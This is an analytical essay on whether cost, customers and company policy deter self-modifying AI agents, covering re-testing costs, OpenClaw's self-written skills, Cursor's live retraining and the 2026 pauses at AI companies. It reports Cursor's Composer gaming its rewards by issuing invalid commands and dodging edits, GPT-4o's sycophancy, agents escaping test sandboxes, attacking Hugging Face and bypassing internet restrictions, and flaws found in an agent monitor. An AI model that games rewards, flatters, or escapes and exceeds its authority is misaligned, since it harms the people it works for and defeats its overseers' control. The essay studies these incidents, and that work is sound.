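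A large AI company could pay even $27.7 million a year for one product that changes for everyone at once. The cost becomes prohibitive when each customer's copy changes separately. One GPU can serve 2,000 adapters, but running the full PaperBench test once on each would cost $19 million, and running it daily would cost nearly $7 billion a year. A unique version also gets no outside testing, whereas academics and auditors can test a frozen model shared by thousands of customers, and their results apply to everyone who uses it.

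### Which tests a company could shrink

Tests with fixed questions and known answers are easy to automate and shrink. Researchers have cut MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, from 14,000 questions to 100 questions with an error of about 2 per cent. For a larger collection of tests, they ranked models in nearly the same order with 100 to 200 times less computing. Agent tests shrink only 2 to 3.5 times, because each task is long and its outcome varies. Even with a 3.5-fold saving, running PaperBench daily would cost about $1 million a year. Tests that involve training a model hardly shrink.

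These savings come from studies of how to rank models, which has a different purpose from safety testing. A hundred questions may show which of two agents is better and still miss a fault that appears once in a thousand jobs. To be 95 per cent confident that a fault is rarer than one in a thousand, a company needs about 3,000 attempts without seeing it. Running one set of 50 coding problems costs $4 to $1,600, or 8 cents to $32 per problem. At those rates, 3,000 attempts would cost $240 to $96,000 for each version.

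Software companies often save money by re-running only the tests for the part they changed. This should work for some scaffold edits. If an agent changes how it displays a file, the company can test file handling and leave the rest for later. Selective testing is riskier for changes to weights and memory, which can affect unrelated behavior, as when harmless coding practice weakened agents' refusals of malicious requests.

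A company could reasonably run the cheap tests after every change, including tests of whether the agent refuses harmful requests, permission checks and ordinary software tests. It could run the long agent tests monthly or after a large change. It would spend even less if it held changes for a quarter and tested them together, but then the product would change about as often as ordinary software does, and the agent would no longer adapt continuously. Re-testing costs therefore discourage frequent changes more than they discourage change itself.

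### Whether falling prices will remove the deterrent

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small model, cost 12 cents per million tokens and scored 53 per cent. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the price of matching GPT-4's performance on these questions fell 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, though the fastest declines were recent and may not last.

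Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that prices fell more slowly, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, in *The Price of Progress*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Their measure suits self-modifying agents better because they multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark, and recent models often cost less per token but use many more tokens to reason. They also covered a later period, April 2024 to November 2025. They attribute about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

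Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that token prices halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. Prices therefore fall by a factor of only 1.9 and 1.6 a year, respectively. If the models within each class also improved over time, the price of a fixed level of ability fell faster.

It is less certain whether a completed task has become cheaper since then. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates that the cost rose between April 2025 and July 2026, but the margin of error includes both a substantial fall and a larger rise. The paper had token counts only from the summer of 2026 and applied them to all the earlier months, so it could not show whether a model had started using more or fewer tokens. The result doesn't contradict the decline that Gundlach's group found, because the data cannot test it.

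Meanwhile, the best models are getting more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are bigger and reason for longer. Whether a self-modifying product gets cheaper therefore depends on which model its customers want. If today's ability is good enough, a 5- to 10-fold annual fall in the price of that ability would cut the $3.5 million bill for daily testing to between $35,000 and $139,000 after two years. If customers always want the latest model and its cost triples each year, the bill would reach $31 million over the same period.

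Demand could also keep prices up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the supply of computing. A company short of GPUs has to serve fewer paying customers to run more searches and tests, so these cost it lost revenue as well as electricity and hardware.

### Open models and people who pay a different bill

Even if cost deters the leading companies, others can modify models whose weights are public, and they don't have to pay to train them. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best of these open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January, up from three months in its previous estimate. For the four-month figure, Epoch counted an open model as having caught up once the closed one was no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is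 six months.

The true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their best systems. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber skills. But even a one-year lag would give little lasting protection if the only deterrent were the cost of reaching a certain level of ability.

Serving a modified model also adds less expense for someone who runs an open model on their own computer. They have no other users to share a batch with, so a modified copy costs no more to run than the original. According to Epoch AI, models that fit on consumer GPUs catch up with frontier performance within a year. A hobbyist is also unlikely to pay for the re-testing that a careful company would do, so the expense mainly discourages people who take re-testing seriously.

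### What cheaper computing does not reduce

Cheaper computing lowers the cost of each attempt in a search, though a company may spend the savings on more attempts. It also lowers the cost of serving models, but it doesn't reduce how much more separate model copies cost relative to a shared model. If separate copies cost four times as much today, they could still cost four times as much when both are ten times cheaper, and a rival selling the shared model could still charge less. The price difference would matter less to customers once both prices were low.

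Re-testing includes human work that does not get cheaper as computing does. People have to write new tests, because agents can learn to game the old ones. They also have to find mistakes in the tests. In the original version of τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks. If a reviewer who costs $100 an hour spends two hours on each day's changes, reviewing one version would cost $73,000 a year. That would exceed the computing bill for daily PaperBench runs after two years if computing gets 10 times cheaper each year, or after three if it gets 5 times cheaper. Reviewing 1,000 separately changing copies would cost $73 million a year.

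Testing also takes time. A PaperBench attempt runs for 12 hours, so even a company that runs all 20 papers at once cannot finish testing a version that the agent replaces after an hour. The company must either hold back each change until the results arrive or let customers use versions that have not passed.

These costs favour a product with shared, frozen weights and a small personal memory, because it is cheap to serve. But testing it properly after each change costs as much as re-testing a product with separate weights for each user, since the notes stored in memory can also change behaviour. A company can avoid nearly all the extra expense by treating memory as ordinary customer data and skipping those tests, so the cheapest way to sell a self-modifying agent leaves its changes unchecked.

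## What companies have released to customers

Businesses that build AI agents for their own work mostly control them closely. But some popular AI tools rewrite their own instructions, or run on a model whose weights change several times a day. A company might hesitate to sell such a tool because users' reactions made two earlier products worse, and their makers had to withdraw them.

### Two withdrawals

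Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter in March 2016. Within hours it was repeating users' offensive messages, and it later wrote racially and politically charged posts of its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay. Microsoft took it offline within a day, apologised publicly, and designed its next English-language chatbot, Zo, to avoid politics. Repeating users' messages is not self-modification, but Tay's own posts come closer to it if they drew on what users had taught it.

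GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, became more flattering after an update in April 2025, although nobody had attacked it. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week that spring. OpenAI updates such models by reinforcement learning: the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In April the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes probably weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

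OpenAI's automatic tests of the update generally showed good results, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The rollout began on a Thursday. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, then started a full rollback on Monday that took about a day.

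The visible consequences for OpenAI were the rollback and two public explanations. Afterwards it promised to test for sycophancy, to announce even subtle updates, and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even when user trials look good. Its list of changes did not include dropping user ratings from training.

OpenAI's staff chose the reward signals for GPT-4o and approved the launch, so the model did not retrain itself. But the case weakens the claim that buyers deter unwelcome changes. The customers who tried the changed model approved of it, much as customers gave high ratings to the agent that handed out needless refunds. Pressure to withdraw the GPT-4o change built up only after it had been released to the whole public.

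### How businesses build agents for their own work

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied agents that organisations had already put to work. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, 86 of which described systems in full or pilot use. Most of these agents had little freedom:

- 68 per cent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent took fewer than five.
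- 14 of the 20 interviewed teams used a model without adjusting its weights. Five trained theirs on examples, though three of those did so only for some clients, and one used reinforcement learning.
- 79 per cent wrote the agent's instructions by hand, often with a model's help. Only 9 per cent used software that improves instructions automatically, as GEPA does.
- 16 of the 20 teams laid down the sequence of tasks in advance. One let its agent explore without such limits, but only in a sandbox.

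The teams had practical reasons for not changing the weights. Training takes a lot of work, and a team has to repeat it when the supplier upgrades the underlying model. Even replacing one frozen model with another can break the instructions and tests a team built around the old one, so some teams keep the old model running alongside its replacement. The same wish for stability might deter self-modification.

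Technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top development priority for 38 per cent of the survey's respondents. Compliance came first for 17 per cent and governance for 3 per cent. Teams compensated for agents' unreliability by limiting what the agents could do. One agent that investigates software failures can read the company's systems and write a report, but an engineer has to make the repair. About half of the deployed agents served the organisation's own employees. Interviewed teams said they started with employees because mistakes had less serious consequences and experts were available to catch them.

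These figures describe a particular group, because Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through their own professional network and advertised the survey at events for people who build agents. Every question was optional, so the figures on steps cover only 60 systems. The researchers warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### Popular agents have more freedom

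The best-known commercial agents often work with much less supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 general-purpose agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025 and either attracted wide interest or came from a major company. The researchers used public documents and, where possible, demonstrations, but did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 made substantive comments.

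Two of the five browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use, carry out a task from start to finish without letting the user step in. With many business agents, the customer chooses the triggers and permissions by hand, and the agent then acts without anyone's involvement whenever a trigger occurs, such as an email arriving. Coding agents that work from a command line tend to require the user's approval before they edit a file or run a command.

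Pan's group mostly saw agents that organisations had built for particular jobs, whereas Staufer's group selected products partly for their popularity. The ten-step limit therefore describes what many businesses choose when they build their own agents, but it does not apply to every agent people use.

Autonomy is also different from self-modification, so step counts and autonomy levels don't measure how much a product changes after release. Comet could take a hundred steps and be the same agent afterwards, while an agent that stops for approval after every step could still store a faulty method and reuse it later.

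Buyers who want a predictable agent have little public information to judge by. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The developers of 25 agents had published no results from their own safety tests, and 23 agents had no public information about testing by outsiders. Nine agents had published capability scores, but only four had a safety report on the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

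Companies may have run tests that they did not publish, but customers cannot reward results they have not seen. Buyers of agents are therefore partly in the position of the buyers in Ely and Szentes's model, who could not tell the machines apart.

Neither study surveyed customers about what they would pay for a product that stayed the same. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, 62 per cent of which were at least experimenting with agents in mid-2025. The survey shows that companies are interested in agents, but not what would make them refuse one.

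### Agents that write their own instructions

Storing memories is probably the most common way that products change after release, and it can make other faults worse. OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT's memory of a user made its flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happens in general.

OpenClaw, a free agent that became popular in early 2026, goes further. It runs on its owner's computer, uses a model such as Claude or Gemini, and can connect to email and financial services. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) explains that OpenClaw keeps files describing its memory, identity and skills, loads them in every session and updates them as it learns. A skill is a written procedure for a type of task, sometimes with a script attached. According to lispmeister's *Making OpenClaw Self-Aware* (2026), the agent doesn't robustly rewrite its core program or the model's weights.

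Nobody has published a reliable count of OpenClaw's users. *OpenClaw*, a page in an online guide to AI agents, reports 373,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2026, but a star is only a kind of bookmark. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports over a million skills in online marketplaces, but that number doesn't reliably show how many people use them either.

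Downloads give further evidence of what users want. *VeriGrey* (2026) reports that the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's own marketplace, lets an agent find and add new skills without being told to. People who visit a skill marketplace are more interested than most in agents that gain new abilities. Even so, many of them chose to let their agents decide which skills to add when they could have decided themselves.

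OpenClaw's developers have made a similar choice about skills that an agent writes for itself. Early on, they called the feature experimental, left it off by default and recommended that a person approve each new skill. OpenClaw's blog post *Skill Workshop* justified the approval step by noting that a user can ignore one bad answer, but a bad skill also affects later work. The agent therefore had to submit each skill as a draft, which stayed inactive until the user accepted it.

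In one version of OpenClaw's documentation, *Skill Workshop*, the agent needed the user's permission by default before it could use its own draft. By a later version, OpenClaw had removed that prompt from the default settings. According to an unofficial guide also called *Skill Workshop*, by October 2026 a new installation learned automatically and edited its skills directly, without saving the earlier version.

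OpenClaw's current documentation, again titled *Skill Workshop*, describes some restored protections. After every ten rounds of model output in a conversation, a background process reviews the agent's recent work and saves anything it judges worth keeping. OpenClaw runs a security scan and stores the previous version before making a change. By default, it doesn't wait for the user's approval, but the user can reverse a change by typing "undo" or switch to a mode that produces drafts to approve first.

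In the self-modification loop described earlier, a person used to decide which skills the agent retained. Now the agent decides unless the owner changes the setting, and the person can veto its decision afterwards. The most likely explanation is that people get tired of approving things, as one would expect from Müller and colleagues' trade-off between usefulness and control.

Owners can veto a change only if they notice it. OpenClaw's control panel displays each background change, but by default the agent does not announce these changes in messaging apps such as Telegram, where many owners talk to it. OpenClaw also keeps only the ten newest saved versions of each skill. If a skill changed once a day and the owner noticed after two weeks, the original version would be gone.

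The marketplace ClawHub lists Openclaw Soul, an add-on that turns the agent into what its makers call a self-evolving framework, with lasting changes to behaviour, memory and permissions. But the automatic review on ClawHub's *Openclaw Soul* page advises people to install it only if they want those changes, and to choose conservative permissions first.

OpenClaw is weaker evidence about what businesses will buy, because its users pay nothing for the software and many are enthusiasts who accept some risk. The project has no sales to lose if an agent misbehaves, and an agent with access to its owner's email can cause trouble for people who never installed the software.

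### Weights that change several times a day

Cursor, a paid code editor, retrains its models on its customers' work. Its Tab model suggests what a programmer might type next and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes the method, which turns each customer's decision about a suggestion into a reward.

In a simplified version, the model gets 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject, and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

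0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25 per cent chance of being right. Updating the weights requires users' reactions to the current version, so Cursor has to release each version before it can train the next. Releasing a version and collecting the reactions took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain contrasts this with most other providers, which release a new model every few months.

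The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, they accepted about 1 per cent more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Nearly all of the benefit came from showing programmers fewer bad suggestions.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens from customers' sessions, turns the customers' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no significant decline. In trials against the previous model, Composer's edits survived in customers' code 2.28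 per cent more often, customers sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies and responses came 10.3 per cent faster.

Composer also learned to game its rewards. At first, Cursor threw out any training example in which the model issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, so the failures never counted against it. Later, it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring, before the model had almost stopped editing, and changed the reward.

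Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in a live product than in a simulation, because real customers want their work done and object when it isn't. That is plausible for code, which either runs or fails. It is less convincing as a general rule, because customers can correct a model only for faults that they notice and dislike, and GPT-4o's users rewarded the fault instead of objecting to it.

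Fast retraining also limits testing. On a five-hour cycle, Cursor could release two newer versions before finishing a single attempt at PaperBench, the research test discussed earlier, which takes 12 hours. Only short tests fit within the cycle, and they are the least likely to catch a rare fault or one that develops over a long job.

The products differ in who accepts a change as well as in what changes:

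| Product | What changes | Who accepts the change | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's memory | Notes about the user and past work | The agent | 373,000 GitHub stars for OpenClaw as a whole |
| OpenClaw's learned skills | Procedures and scripts | The agent, unless the owner chooses to approve drafts | On by default |
| Cursor Tab | Weights shared by all users | Cursor | Over 400 million requests a day |
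| Cursor Composer | Weights shared by all users | Cursor, after a set of tests | Billions of tokens per round of training |

Cursor keeps its serving costs down because everyone shares the latest version, though it is exploring models tailored to particular organisations.

### Do buyers want stability, or only better results?

Most of the agents in Pan and colleagues' study change only when people revise them. Customers may value predictability for its own sake, which would keep demand for self-modifying products limited however good they become. Or self-modification may not have worked well enough to sell in 2025, and the deterrent would then fade as the technique improves.

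Pan and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. They conclude that organisations deliberately give up some capability for control, and they think human oversight could remain a design principle even after agents improve. Teams that keep an old model running because a more capable one breaks their workflow clearly value stability.

Much of what the teams said also fits the second explanation. They complained that training takes effort and has to be repeated after each upgrade, problems that better tools could solve. Two teams did not adjust the weights because the models already did the job, and three planned to use more reinforcement learning. Many also lacked quick feedback to learn from. If an agent that prepares insurance claims makes a mistake, it may not come to light until a patient's approval is late or money is lost.

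Programming has the opposite conditions. Composer usually gets a customer's reaction within an hour, and a programmer can discard a bad edit. Cursor constantly retrains its models in this setting, which suggests that companies adopt the technique where it works and mistakes are easy to undo. The timing also supports this, since Pan and colleagues finished collecting data in November 2025, before OpenClaw became popular and before Cursor announced that it was retraining Composer on live use.

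The second explanation seems better supported for memory, skills and frequent retraining. Customers appear to care more about dependable results than about whether the product has changed internally, and many may not know that it has. Companies therefore have good reason to hide or smooth over the changes, but only a weak reason to avoid them. None of these products edits its own stated objective, so they provide little evidence about how customers would react to one that did.

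Companies that say they avoid self-modification because "it is unreliable" could be expressing either a lasting preference or a complaint about today's technology. Letting customers choose between a fixed and a learning version of the same agent, at the same price and with the same published failure rate, would distinguish the two better than asking companies would. If most customers chose the fixed version, or would pay extra for it, that would show a preference for stability itself, while if most chose the learning version, the earlier reluctance was about quality.

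OpenClaw's developers could run a rough version of this test now, since owners can already let the agent learn freely, ask for drafts or turn background learning off. Most people keep the default settings, so the developers would have to assign the starting mode at random and count how many owners switched in each direction. Repeating Pan and colleagues' survey would help for business agents. If agents had become much more reliable by then and people still stepped in within ten steps, that would be good evidence that buyers want control for its own sake.

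## Self-improvement inside AI companies, and the pauses of 2026

An AI company can profit from self-improvement without selling a self-improving product. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research came from models it had not released, so customers could not accept or refuse them.

A company might still hold back from using AI in this way because it fears an accident, because its leaders or staff think the work is wrong, because it expects a law restricting it, or because it thinks caution will be good for business. Several companies stopped some of this work in 2026, so there is now some evidence of which reasons matter.

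### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. It also reports that its engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company says this second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

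Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, estimated how producing eight times as much code affects research output. He concludes that if each line is as useful as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, though others at METR disagree.

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the quality of the code. Suppose coding makes up a share s of the work, and output grows like this:

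gain in output = (gain in code)^s

If coding is a third of a researcher's job, writing eight times as much code doubles their output. But if the new code takes twice as many lines to do the same thing, the real gain in code is only fourfold, and output rises by 59 per cent.

Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is still much worse at choosing goals. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic says Claude "leads" work that it rates as AL4 on its own scale, which Claude does under human supervision.

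Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. If the models tend to give Claude too much credit, the 26 per cent figure is too high. The company could check this by asking outside researchers to rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

OpenAI makes a similar claim in *Research acceleration* (2026). By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" by September, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that a person had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

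According to the companies, people still choose the goals, and AI does more and more of the work towards them. This is breeding in the sense used earlier, with the companies relying heavily on the AI they are breeding.

### An outside estimate from inside Anthropic

METR has since made its own estimate of how much Anthropic's AI development has sped up. Its staff worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on computing and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

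The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusion that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

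Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, although it considers this number very uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists them and makes few fully autonomous contributions.

These figures look inconsistent with what Anthropic said earlier. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company thought AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. In September it still found no sustained doubling.

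The estimates differ partly because they use different baselines. METR compares Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, while the August statement compares it with the pace Anthropic would have now without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic without AI would now be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. AI would then be making research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2), which is less than double.

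The estimates also differ partly because they cover different models. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic published with the model in September, put the acceleration at 1.5 or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 raised this to 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because METR had data on newer models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders who track only released models will therefore notice an acceleration late.

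Even so, METR thinks that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated how much the company was speeding up. The report rated the risk from automated research as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that the company was less sure of this rating than before because its best tests had become too easy for its models.

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defends the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the details means that the people best placed to judge the risk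 cannot show the public why they are worried.

### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR does. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, people using its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

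Earlier surveys had the same problem. After Anthropic reported that staff felt four times as productive with Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what question staff had been given and how long they had spent answering it. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and Anthropic's framing.

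Experiments that time people's work have found much smaller effects. In early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later METR study, some of the same programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. The true gains may have been much larger, because the study tended to miss the developers and tasks that benefited most. These experiments also tested older models, so they give more reason to doubt self-reports than to doubt a speed-up at Anthropic in late 2026.

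A large gain in coding might produce only a small gain overall. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that AI made engineering at a leading company 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. One reason is that engineering is only part of the labour that goes into better algorithms, and researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Another is that better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of progress, and the rest comes from more computing and data.

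Not every leap in AI progress comes from AI itself. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's statement that its researchers made the advances behind Mythos Preview without significant help from the models of the time. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

METR's own estimate could be too high, because the index covers tasks with easily checked answers, where models may improve faster than on other work, and because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low if automating more of the research speeds it up further. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

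Mowshowitz relays an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads research at Anthropic by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to hand over to Claude as the first quarter was. If Claude's main weakness is judgement, the last part could be much harder.

Even a modest acceleration helps a company a great deal in a close race. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, only a few months often separate the leading American companies. A company that doubles its pace for three months gains three months on a rival whose pace stays the same. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to use AI in-house, and one that stopped while its rivals continued could lose its lead within a quarter.

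### A weaker pledge and a model held back

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs for increasingly capable models, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

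The change did not stop anything, and Anthropic lost nothing by making it. If it makes an accident more likely, most of the harm will fall on other people. The change also closely matches what Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts for a leader with a rival close behind.

Anthropic had made a similar policy revision before. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level in detail before it reached the third. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025, it had published only broad criteria for the fourth level. A spokesperson said that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels worked.

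Yet Anthropic also held back a valuable product. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay by a programmer, reports that Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead as a result, though this is his own estimate.

Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos before customers did. The company's chart of code output marks the date of internal access to Mythos Preview separately from its later announcement. Delaying release this way protects the public from misuse of the model, but does not slow its use in building the next one.

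### Halts after AI agents got out of control

The next pauses did affect internal work, and they followed incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. OpenAI then stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

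OpenAI lost training time, and Hugging Face suffered the attack. The delay for customers was short, as OpenAI began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after the large run resumed. Competitors did not wait for OpenAI. Elon Musk's AI company released Grok 4.6 on 12 August.

In late July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained access to three real organisations during badly configured security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company halted cybersecurity tests run by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a simulated workplace in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Because Anthropic had its own incidents to respond to, this pause is poor evidence that one company's restraint spreads to another.

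It also shows that a company can stop some internal work without delaying its products. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it reported the pause.

OpenAI soon paused work again. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had also paused other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the wider pause to the 20 September incident. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents probed American government websites.

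This stop was much broader than the one in August, and OpenAI gave no end date. It said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Internal monitoring was one area that needed work. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaving agents.

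On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up whatever the new model would have earned, but it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

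An agent that exceeds its authority is both dangerous and a poor product, because businesses cannot safely give it access to their accounts or files. This is the clearest case in 2026 of the deterrent that Boudry and Friederich expect, in which a company withholds a disobedient system. But the decision was about release, so it does not show that a company would refuse to use such a system in-house if it could contain it.

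### Calls for a slower pace

Between the incidents, some of the same companies began to call for restraint. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI developers to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. AI company employees also signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

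Support for the idea did little to stop new releases. Anthropic itself released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. On 30 September Google announced its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, although it initially restricted who could use it. Google went ahead despite having an unusually good opportunity to follow a rival's pause, since its AI laboratory had supported a slower pace and its closest rival, OpenAI, had just stopped much of its training.

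Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, publicly suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had already postponed its Muse model because of safety and security concerns. He implied that companies need no agreement because each can be relied on to postpone its own unsafe products. But a company that delays a product can still use the model in-house, and rivals can't learn from the delay how fast its research is moving.

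### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

At the end of November, Amodei announced several measures that applied directly to the use of AI to build better AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports the main ones:

- Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models.
- It moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January. This is a delay of at least six weeks, and it will be longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its safety and security by then.
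- It has postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

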